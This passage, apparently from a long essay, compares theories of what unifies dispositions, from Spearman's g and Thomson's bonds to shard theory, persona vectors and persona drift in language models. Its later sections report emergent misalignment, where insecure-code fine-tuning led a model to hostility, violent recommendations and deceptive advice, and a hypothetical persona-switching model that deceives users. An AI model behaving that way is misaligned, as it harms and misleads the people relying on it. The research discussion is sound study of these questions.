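Early in the twentieth century, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a person's score x on any test i has two parts:

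xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here g is the person's level of a general factor that affects every test, and λᵢ, the test's *loading*, is how strongly g affects that test. The specific part, sᵢ, covers whatever only that test requires. If the scores and g all have a standard deviation of 1, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56.

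With four tests, the correlations have to meet the *tetrad condition*:

r₁₂·r₃₄ = r₁₃·r₂₄

Both sides must be equal because each is the product of the same four loadings. Spearman treated correlations that came close enough to this pattern as proof of a general factor. By the same reasoning, if the correlations among people's refusals, morning runs, punctual payments and finished reports fit the pattern, a single strength of will would be the common cause of all four.

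### Thomson's dice

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) answered Spearman by modelling each test score as the total rolled on a certain set of dice. If two tests share dice, their scores correlate, and the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' dice counts. For example, a test with 20 dice and one with 21 that share five correlate at 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24.

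Thomson used 145 dice for ten tests. 109 dice counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several but never more than five, so no die counted towards all ten. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, as if they were testing a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion. The criterion measures how nearly proportional the columns in a table of correlations are, which is another form of the tetrad condition. A perfect general factor gives a value of 1. The dice gave 1.04, after a correction for sampling error that can push the value slightly above 1.

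Thomson also calculated what the correlations would be in the long run. They differed from those of a real general factor by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to reduce the experimental error to that size. He claimed only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish general ability from overlapping group factors, not that general ability was a fiction.

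Thomson had designed this arrangement by hand, so it was fair to ask how often anything like it would occur naturally. According to *A gaggle of g's*, his theory matured only in 1950 and 1951, when "sampled bonds" replaced the hand-picked dice. Van der Maas (2006) credits the idea to both Thomson and Edward Thorndike, and describes bonds as many small, uncorrelated processes from which each task draws a sample. For Thorndike, who proposed the law of effect, a bond was a learned link between a situation and a response. The theory is therefore close to the operation claim, applied to ability.

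### How random bonds imitate one cause

Suppose there are 10,000 independent bonds of equal importance, and four tests draw on random samples of 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of them. Test 1 draws on 6,400 bonds and test 2 on 4,900. On average they share 64% of 49% of the total, or 3,136. The rule for dice then gives a correlation of 3,136/√(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. In general, if pᵢ is the proportion of bonds that test i draws on, the expected correlation between tests i and j is √(pᵢ·pⱼ).

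| Pair of tests | Bonds in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 4 | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 1,764 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | 1,225 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 900 | 0.30 |

These correlations meet the tetrad condition, since 0.56 × 0.30 and 0.48 × 0.35 both equal 0.168. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 fits all six correlations perfectly, although there is no such factor.

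Failing the condition would be only slightly more informative. If tests 1 and 2 shared 4,000 bonds, their correlation would be 0.71 and the two products would be 0.214 and 0.168. That would rule out both a single factor behind all four tests and purely random sampling, but a defender of bonds could say that similar tests draw on similar bonds.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. *Measuring mental capacity* describes it as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two imply radically different things about the brain. Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, looked for a prediction that would distinguish them. If a test's correlations depend on how many bonds it uses, then a very simple test, such as reacting quickly to a light, should correlate only weakly with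 intelligence. This is the right kind of argument, but it requires an independent way to count the bonds used in a reaction. Without one, a defender of bonds can always say that there are more of them than we thought.

Van der Maas adds a third possibility, that abilities help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. The woman's habits might also reinforce one another. Running could make her breathing easier and cigarettes less appealing, without strength of will causing either change.

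All of these models concern differences between people, which limits what we can learn from them about any one person. If everyone had an equally strong will, it would produce no correlations, even if it controlled everything they did. Conversely, strict parents might teach their children sobriety and punctuality as two unrelated habits. The habits would correlate across the population because they share a past cause, although nothing connects them in any child now.

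### Is honesty one trait?

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May of the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classwork, games and take-home tests. Children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and scores on different kinds of honesty test correlated at about 0.2 on average. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits, each tied to its own situation.

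Maller (1934), in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, applied Spearman's tetrad criterion to correlations from the inquiry. In 1963, Roger Burton reanalysed the honesty tests, focusing on the more reliable ones, and found a general factor that accounted for a third to a half of the variation. Thomson's dice had shown that a general factor can appear without a single cause, so neither analysis could establish that a single trait produces honest behaviour.

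The low correlations between single acts don't refute a general tendency either, because totals over many acts can correlate much more strongly. If single tests correlate at 0.2, a total from ten tests will correlate with a total from ten others at (10 × 0.2)/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71. So Hartshorne and May could be right that one act of cheating hardly predicts another, and parents could also be right that some children are more honest than others. The correlation between totals might still reflect either one trait or many bonds.

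More recent studies disagree about how consistent people are. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024), researchers gave people three chances to cheat, up to three years apart, either to earn money or to avoid tedious work. They found strong consistency in most cases. Keller and Kiss (2024), in *Who cheats?*, found that surprisingly few adolescents cheated on both occasions studied. But such figures need a baseline. If 20% of pupils cheated each time, 4% would cheat twice by chance alone, and only 20% would do so even if pupils were perfectly consistent.

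*How often do you cheat?* reports how many of three tasks each of 63 people cheated on. These counts need to be compared with the baseline in the last row of the table, which gives the numbers to expect if everyone had the same 49% chance of cheating on every task, independent of their other choices.

| Tasks on which a person cheated | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People observed | 8 | 28 | 17 | 10 |
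| People expected by chance | 9 | 24 | 23 | 7 |

The two rows are close, so these counts provide little evidence of honest and dishonest types. The article concludes that how much people cheat is stable across tasks because a test failed to detect much variability, but 63 people is a small sample for detecting it.

### Measuring self-control

If one ability unifies what people do, self-control is a more obvious candidate than honesty. In 2000 Akira Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students nine tasks that tested *executive functions*, the mental processes that control other processes. The tasks required switching between rules, updating items in memory, or inhibiting a ready response. Three factors fitted the results better than one, but they correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.63. Miyake's team described this as both unity and diversity. Overlapping bonds could produce such a pattern,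 especially if similar tasks share more of them.

*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) reports on a much wider range of tests. The researchers gave 522 people 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, most of them related to regulating behaviour in pursuit of long-term goals. The tasks included stopping a movement on a signal and choosing between sooner and later rewards. From the results, the researchers calculated 193 measures.

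People who described themselves as self-controlled did hardly any better on the tasks than other people, which is evidence against self-control being one thing. Correlations between tasks and questionnaires were so weak that the researchers analysed them separately, and found five factors in the tasks and twelve in the questionnaires. They then used these factors to predict outcomes such as drinking, smoking, debt and mental health in people whose data they hadn't used to fit the prediction. The questionnaire factors explained 10% of the variation on average, and the task factors 1%. Different outcomes also depended on different factors; for instance, a willingness to take social risks predicted lifetime smoking better than impulsivity did.

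Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that self-regulation is probably only a summary label for many interactions between people and their surroundings that have little in common except a conflict between a desire and a goal.

One objection is that unreliable tasks can hide a real common cause. A subgroup of 150 people repeated the whole battery after 115 days on average, according to Enkavi (2017). On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the two sessions, the questionnaires averaged 0.80 and the tasks only 0.45. Unreliability shrinks correlations by a known amount:

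observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For a typical task and questionnaire, the shrinking factor is √(0.45 × 0.80) = 0.6, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. Between two typical tasks, the same correlation would appear as 0.23.

*Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* explains why good experiments can have this fault. Researchers design tasks to produce an effect in nearly everyone, such as slower responses when a word names a different colour from the one it is printed in. The more uniform the effect, the worse the task is at ranking people. This is another reason a mechanism that everybody shares may not show up in the correlations.

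The objection about unreliability is partly right. In Eisenberg's data, the five task factors accounted for 23% of the variation in the task measures, or 68% after correcting for unreliability, so the tasks had more structure than their raw scores showed. But unreliability can't explain why the tasks and questionnaires were so weakly correlated, because even a perfect correlation would have appeared as about 0.6. Combining many tasks into factors also made the scores much more reliable, yet they still predicted almost nothing about people's lives.

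The questionnaires have a different weakness. A woman who has smoked for twenty years may rate herself as impulsive because she knows that she smokes. Her rating then predicts her smoking only because it already summarizes that habit, as Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

These studies make it unlikely that differences in one broad trait, willpower, explain most of people's successes and failures. They provide much less evidence about whether one person's intentions are integrated. The woman could score average on every task and still revise her August plans as soon as she sees they clash with her resolution.

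### Changing the cause

Researchers have to change something to distinguish between models that predict the same correlations. Suppose they could raise Spearman's g by one standard deviation. Scores on the four tests would rise by 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. If there were only bonds and no g, changing one bond at random would have about a 3% chance of affecting all four tests (0.64 × 0.49 × 0.36 × 0.25). Most single changes would affect some tests but not others.

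The change has to be narrow, though. Suppose each of the 10,000 bonds has a standard deviation of 1, and a good night's sleep strengthens each by 0.01. Test 1 draws on 6,400 bonds, so its total rises by 6,400 × 0.01 = 64. The standard deviation of that total is √6,400 = 80, so the score rises by 64/80 = 0.8 standard deviations. The other tests rise by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, exactly as if g had increased. Carruthers notes that a sleepless night weakens many kinds of self-control at once, but for the same reason this is poor evidence that they depend on a single faculty.

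Researchers also have to change the suspected cause rather than one of its effects. If two lamps share a switch, unscrewing one bulb leaves the other lamp on. Paying the woman to run every morning might make her run more without affecting her refusals, even if the same resolve had led to both. If her refusals became easier over several months, that would suggest either that running supports them directly or that the payments had strengthened the resolve.

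Outcome devaluation in rats is a small example of such a change. If a rat had learned to get a food by pressing, pulling and poking, devaluing that food should reduce all three actions at once, but not three similar actions that earned something else. The food's value would then be a common cause, though a very local one. To run a similar test on people, researchers could give them many ways to earn gold and then tell them that gold now loses money. Researchers can make much more precise changes inside language models.

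For the woman, the suspected cause might be her wish to be healthy while her children grow up. Suppose a scan shows that her lungs are unusually vulnerable to smoke. If the wish governs many dispositions, she should refuse cigarettes more firmly and also change things she has never connected with smoking, such as her plan to install a wood stove. An associationist could say that the word "smoke" is linked to both cigarettes and wood stoves. The experimenters would therefore need a comparison message with nearly the same words but the opposite meaning, such as that her lungs are unusually resistant to smoke.

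### New situations and hidden conflicts

A common cause could be a source of drive, like whatever fails in akinetic mutism, rather than a representation of a goal. To find out whether a goal organises the woman's behaviour, researchers could test her in situations where familiar cues have unfamiliar consequences.

Suppose a woman has resolved not to smoke and has been refusing cigarettes. At a children's party, someone offers her a chocolate cigarette from a realistic packet. Later, a waiter brings her a water pipe that looks like nothing she has ever refused. If her refusals depend on learned associations with packets and lighters, she may refuse the chocolate and try the pipe. If they depend on her resolution, she will accept the chocolate and refuse the pipe. One such choice would prove little, since she may have heard about water pipes before, but a series of choices that looked inconsistent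 and served one goal would be hard to explain by similarity to past cues.

Conflicts between intentions provide a more demanding test. The woman still intends both to stop smoking and to smoke with her brother in August. An experimenter could get her to think about both plans together, without rewarding or criticising either, and see whether she revises one. If she does, she should also change what depended on it, perhaps by cancelling her train ticket or telling her brother she won't join him on the porch. If the plans were two separate habits, both would persist until something in August weakened one of them.

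The accounts predict the following results.

| What the experimenter does | Separate links | Habits that support one another | A shared drive | A shared goal or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains one disposition directly | Others stay the same | Others slowly follow | Others stay the same | Others stay the same |
| Changes the suspected cause | Only responses linked to the change are affected | The effect spreads slowly | All become stronger or weaker at once | All change at once, in whatever way serves the goal |
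| Gives a familiar cue a new consequence | Old response | Old response | Old response, with more or less vigour | Response that suits the consequence |
| Points out a conflict | Both intentions remain | Both intentions remain | Both intentions remain | The agent revises one |

These predictions apply to simple versions of each account. An associationist can explain any one result afterwards by adding links that inhibit other links, or links to whole classes of situation. Such explanations become less convincing with each new situation that needs its own link. A plan theorist can also explain some failed predictions, since people with good plans sometimes overlook a conflict or don't care enough to resolve it.

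### Would a good summary be enough?

Daniel Dennett would say that an agent needs no such inner unifier. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a strategy for predicting what something will do. We treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and expect it to act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour, it really has those beliefs and desires, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour.

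Dennett considers beliefs real patterns, not convenient fictions. *Real Patterns* (1991) uses the example of pictures of regular stripes with random specks. One can describe such a picture dot by dot, or say "stripes" and list the specks. The stripes are a real pattern because the description that mentions them is shorter. Suppose the woman receives 100 offers of a cigarette and refuses 94. Recording every answer takes 100 bits, one for each yes or no. Recording that she refuses with six exceptions takes about 30 bits to identify the exceptions and a few more to state the rule. Describing what she wants and believes can save far more, because it also covers the gum, the lighter she threw out and the friends she warned.

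On this view, Thomson's bonds would not undermine general ability. If one number predicts how well people do on a wide range of tests, it reflects a real pattern, even if 10,000 separate bonds produce that pattern. Likewise, if one set of desires predicts what the woman does, her will is unified in the only sense that matters for agency.

This view has a lot in its favour. It fits how people recognise agents in ordinary life, without examining their brains, and it doesn't make agency depend on a particular kind of mechanism that neuroscientists might fail to find. It also allows for degrees of agency, since a scattered person's behaviour needs a longer description.

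However, a compact description doesn't show that anything is integrating the woman's tendencies. Suppose 20 features of a situation, each present or absent, affect whether she smokes. They can occur in 1,048,576 combinations, but a pure sum of 20 learned links, one for each feature, covers them all with just 20 numbers. This is a problem for an interpretationist who says that anyone who can predict her choices with a few desires, instead of a table with an entry for every combination, must have found what organises them. In a pure sum, though, one fact can't change the significance of another, as learning that a cigarette is made of chocolate changes the significance of the packet.

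Dennett can reasonably reply that a good set of beliefs and desires has to predict those cases too, along with what she does when she hears news or discovers a conflict. This reply brings the two sides much closer. But the interpretationist then needs the same experiments as everyone else, because a description may fit past behaviour and still fail as soon as something changes.

So Dennett may well be right about when to call something an agent, but that doesn't settle whether separate links produce the agent's behaviour. The answer would affect how a therapist could help the woman if she relapsed after six months. If one resolution had sustained all her refusals, restoring it might bring most of them back within a day. If each refusal was a separate habit, she and the therapist would have to rebuild the habits tied to the coffee, the meals and the lighter one at a time.

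## What ties a language model's dispositions together

Nobody can strengthen only the smoker's resolution, but researchers can do something close to that with a neural network by changing a few of its internal activations, or by training it on one narrow task and testing it on others. The results are evidence about whether training gives a network a collection of separate values or something more like a character.

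### Values as shards

The nearest modern relative of Hartley's and Bain's associationism is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. A summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by rewards and activated by certain contexts. Suppose a friend smiles at you and you find this rewarding. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After this happens enough times, you have a friendship shard, which affects your decisions when the friend is around.

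*Shard Theory*, a 2024 review by ErisApprentice, gives the example of a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to keep track of where it might be. Pope and Turner say that when several shards are active at once, they bid for plans. The juice shard favours plans that lead to juice according to the baby's picture of the world.

This is a version of the origin claim, and it partly agrees with the operation claim, since no value governs the others. But the theory involves more than a sum of links. The shards all influence the same plans and draw on the same picture of the world, so a good deal of integration happens before the baby moves. The theory doesn't guarantee that conflicting values are ever weighed against each other. If thoughts of her brother activate one of the smoker's shards and thoughts of her lungs activate another, she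 can buy her train ticket to the cabin without the two shards competing.

### The cheese or the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in a small network that had learned by reinforcement to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the empty corner in others.

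Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divide at some square. They tried to predict the network's choice from the distance between the corner and the cheese, the number of steps from the dividing square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Using the three distances raised this to 82.4%, which removes more than a third of the mistakes, so context affects which goal the network pursues.

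The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent with one goal that weighed the effort of each trip would also be sensitive to distance, but it should count only the steps, because it can't walk through walls. The nearness of the cheese seems to trigger the pursuit of it, much as the click of a lighter triggers the smoker's pursuit of a cigarette.

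The researchers then examined the network's activations. Halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, each a rough map of the maze, and 11 of the grids marked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced those 11 with the same grids from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the dividing square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the network better than any of these edits, so the network must also represent the cheese's location in ways that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

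Pursuing the cheese and pursuing the corner therefore look like separate tendencies, as shard theory predicts. But when the network pursues the cheese, a single marker of the cheese's location redirects a series of moves. The marker is a small common cause of those moves, just as the value of a food is a common cause of the different things a rat does to earn it.

ErisApprentice finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less local. A commenter on *Shard Theory* argues that more advanced AI systems will need explicit goals, like those people have when they deliberately control their actions, and not just a collection of learned habits. That may be right, but the Sokoban network developed plans through reinforcement alone, so learning by reward doesn't by itself limit a system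 to habits.

### One simulator, many characters

Language models first learn from text that millions of people wrote, which suggests that their dispositions group by character rather than by value. In 2022 a writer known as Janus proposed that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar view in 2023. On this view, as Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), such a model can produce a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain or a paranoid conspiracy theorist, depending on the text it has to continue, but it is none of them. Asking what the model itself intends would then be like asking what all of a novelist's characters jointly want.

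Marks and colleagues accept most of this as a description of a model before post-training. Under their persona selection model, post-training then makes one character, the Assistant, the default and refines its traits. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no demonstrations of this. The result resembles the experiments in which a line of text changed what people did. A learned link between the words "Pangolin" and "German" would more easily explain why the model might mention German than why it wrote in German.

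### Directions that change a character

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for what constitutes a character inside a model. They prompted a model to display a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to suppress it, and compared its activations in the two cases. The difference gives a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many units, which they called the trait's *persona vector*. Beckmann and Butlin list seven persona vectors from two fairly small models, for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

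Adding or subtracting such a pattern while the model is running strengthens or weakens the trait in almost any context. A model processes text in successive layers, and adding the pattern has the greatest effect in a narrow band of central layers and almost none in the late ones. So the pattern seems to affect how the model arrives at an answer, not just the tone of a finished one.

The pattern may also extend to the model's evaluations. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks how much a model "prefers" a task. When the model plays the ordinary assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When it plays an evil persona, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing. A drive that only strengthened or weakened every response would not produce this reversal.

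In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) mapped characters more systematically. They asked three models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and to answer a set of questions in each. They averaged each model's activations for each role, which gave 275 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and looked for the few directions along which the points differed most. Beckmann and Butlin report that 70% of the variation was accounted for by 4 directions in one model and by 8 and 19 in the others. In all three, the main direction, which Lu's team called the assistant axis, ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as demon and nomad.

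A few directions can summarise how 275 roles differ without causing any of the differences, and this kind of evidence misled Spearman. Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence. In one conversation, a simulated user gradually drew a model into talking about its own experience until it claimed to be conscious, and its activations drifted away from the assistant end of the axis. When the researchers pushed the activations back each time they passed a threshold, the claims stopped. The axis also exists in the models before post-training, where moving towards the assistant end brings out helpful human characters. Post-training therefore seems to select a region that already existed, though according to *The Assistant Axis* it "only loosely tethers" models to that region.

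### One narrow lesson and its effects

Jan Betley found the most striking evidence for a shared cause by chance. He was fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code. When he asked it about its own alignment with human values, it replied that it was misaligned. Betley and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. Its answers to questions unrelated to code then included hostility to humans, recommendations of violence and deceptive advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

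Beckmann and Butlin put the rate at 50% of the evaluation questions, compared with 0% for models fine-tuned on secure code. This rate depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose, so the contrast with the secure-code models is more informative than the 50%.

This is an unusual intervention test, because training one disposition needn't change others that share its cause. Fine-tuning can change them because it adjusts any part of the network that makes the desired answers more likely, including the cause they share.

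Marks and colleagues explain the effect as a change in the evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's training so far favours a decent assistant over a malicious one by 98% to 2%. A decent assistant would put a flaw into code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. A single flawed answer then raises the share of the malicious character to

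(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.51

If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would have supplied it about equally often, and the share would have stayed at 2%. In a technique called *inoculation prompting*, researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Both models had the same code to imitate. An associationist can say that a different request is a different cue, but it's hard to see why links from coding requests to flawed code should affect what a model says about violence.

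If this explanation is right, fine-tuning should produce the broad change by altering the model's representation of a character, and several teams have found signs of this. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning and found that the change was best explained by a pattern they called a toxic persona, which is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern amplified the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it suppressed it. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports shifted models in very similar directions. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) also showed that training shifts the persona because this reduces the model's errors faster than learning the narrow behaviour does.

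A diffuse change could also have moved many dispositions together, as a good night's sleep does in a person. The results from the secure-code models make this less likely, and the results from weakening a single pattern make it less likely still. However, a persona vector is fairly broad. Marks and colleagues report that the vector for evil breaks down into narrower patterns for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. The model presumably learned to associate these from text in which they often appear together, as the origin claim holds. The operation claim is harder to defend, because adjusting one pattern now moves the whole cluster.

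Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a shared cause connects many of a model's dispositions, but it doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal through them. A spiteful person, for example, can insult a waiter and give a stranger wrong directions without having a goal that both acts serve.

### Roles and characters

Instructions alone often change much less than this. Brennan and Cheong's *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gave 17 characters the same underlying model. It compared the advice of a sceptical character and an earnest one on two problems, a friend's weak novel and a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. Their tones were unmistakably different, but they shared 8 of the 14 pieces of advice. The sceptic mostly added precautions, such as documenting evidence before going to a manager. Two problems are a small sample, and two different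 people might also agree that the user should talk to the coworker first.

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a role, which is a shallow performance, from a persona, which goes deeper. An assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed further into the character does not. Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact when it convincingly played historical roles, while emergent misalignment changed them more broadly.

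### Keeping a character through a conversation

A persona also has to last from one reply to the next. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every word, or piece of a word, and uses them to produce later words. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as a conscious being. They shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier replies about 15% along the assistant axis and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the shift and a language model all ten times with it. This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly because the model uses these stored results, and not only the words it has written.

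*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, a personal agent built on the model Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 the agent stopped answering as Paul, spoke of Paul as someone else, and told its user that it couldn't send messages on Discord, the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the cause was the "heartbeats", automatic messages that reminded the agent at intervals to check for things to do. But the persona never failed in 46 tests with Paul's description in place, including an exact replay of the incident.

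The actual fault was in the software that ran the agent. It included Paul's description in the *system prompt*, the instructions that precede a conversation, only on the first turn of a session. On every later turn, the system prompt was 27,478 characters long instead of 44,654 and lacked the description, although the whole conversation history remained.

Fraile Navarro tested this fault by giving some sessions the description on every turn, which he calls anchoring, and others only at the start. After 1 to 15 heartbeats, each session received the user's original message. At least one sign of failure appeared in 37 of the 40 unanchored sessions and in none of the 20 anchored ones. A single heartbeat was enough, and more heartbeats didn't raise the rate. But when a conversation rich in Paul's character replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 unanchored sessions treated Paul as someone else. Restoring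 the description brought Paul back in all 10 sessions where this was tested.

In the original incident, the agent seemed to recover when the user contradicted it. In the experiment, the same contradiction restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 affected sessions. In a larger set of sessions, Fraile Navarro then asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" One of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 anchored agents, who gave answers like "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood". He developed the scoring scheme for these counts after the coders disagreed. The scheme he had fixed in advance gave similar results, with 0 of 18 recovered agents and 15 of 17 anchored agents answering as Paul.

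He concludes that an agent can represent an identity without enacting it. The recovered agents could still read everything Paul had said and converse normally, but they no longer used "I" to mean Paul. The smoker could be in a similar position at Friday's party if she remembered every word of her resolution, but only as something an earnest woman had said on Sunday.

The agents may not have lost anything. Without Paul's description, "I'm Claude" is an accurate answer, and may only mean that the model was following its current instructions. The study also covers only one model family and one software setup, and the heartbeats differed from the human conversation in content as well as in being automatic. It does show convincingly that normal conversation is poor evidence that an assigned identity is still in effect. But the agents reverted to Claude, the identity their training had given them,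 rather than becoming incoherent or drifting into random characters. The results therefore suggest that the default assistant is fairly robust, even though Paul seems fragile.

### Model, instance or persona

Whether a language model's intentions are unified depends on which entity has them. Beckmann and Butlin review several candidates that philosophers have proposed and add two of their own, the instance-persona and the model-persona.

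| Candidate | What counts as one agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, in all its conversations | It behaves very differently in different contexts |
| Hardware | One machine running the model | One conversation can move between machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Instance | The model's processing of one conversation | Its character can change completely halfway through |
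| Thread | One conversation, even if another model takes over | The new model can't use the old one's stored results |
| Instance-persona | A stretch of one conversation with a single persona | A new persona begins with its predecessor's memories |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind one persona, wherever it is active | No memory connects its conversations |

Jonathan Birch rejects all the candidates proposed before Beckmann and Butlin's. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanging network connect one step of a model's processing to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting agent. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results from earlier steps connect them much more richly. In one open model, the prediction that follows the 101st piece of text draws on the previous 100 through 64,000 separate channels. Some of the information in these channels resembles an intention.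 When the assistant Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a pattern for "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the words towards that ending.

The same example counts against the thread view, which David Chalmers favours. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would have to read the transcript and form its own plan, and might end the line with "habit". The conversation would then continue without the first model's intention to end with "rabbit".

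It is harder to decide whether an agent survives when the persona changes but the model does not. Phineas Gage was still the same man after an iron rod went through his head and radically changed his character, and a conversation that turns malicious likewise keeps its memories. This favours identifying the agent with the instance. But if an agent is whatever has coherent values, it makes sense to count a new agent when the values change. A user who loses her account and later gets the model to produce the same character again may feel that she has found an old friend, which favours the model-persona. However, two conversations with that character could leave it with contradictory beliefs and no way to discover the contradiction, like the two hemispheres of a brain after a callosotomy. The model-persona view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for these is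 still partial.

Paul's case is not decisive. On the instance view, the same agent remained but stopped calling itself Paul. On the instance-persona view, a new agent appeared only if the whole profile of dispositions changed, and Paul may have been a role the ordinary assistant was playing. Fraile Navarro asked the agents who they were, but their answers don't show whether their values had also changed.

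There could also be an agent behind the personas. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among personas. For example, a model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a well-informed character most of the time and switch, for that topic, to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. The system as a whole would then deceive people even though neither character would be lying.

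Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't in its voice. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message announcing a coin flip, where heads meant a task the Assistant prefers and tails meant a harmful one. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the trained model favoured the preferred outcome, while the same model before post-training was usually close to even. This could mean that the network has acquired preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything it writes. In most text outside conversations, though, trained models just continue the document, which counts against a hidden agent that always pursues its goals. Marks and colleagues leave open whether agency outside the personas will grow as developers use more reinforcement learning.

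## Whether a language model's choices express one set of goals

Claude continued a user's coin flip with "heads", a result that favoured one task over another. But a single preference doesn't show whether a model's preferences fit together, as they would if they came from one set of goals, so researchers have asked models to make thousands of choices and looked for a consistent order in the answers.

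### From choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

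They then assigned each outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. Because models don't always give the same answer, they used a Thurstonian model (after the psychologist Louis Thurstone), in which each utility fluctuates around an average. If two outcomes have averages μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the probability of choosing the first is

P = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

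Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets, so equal averages give 50%.

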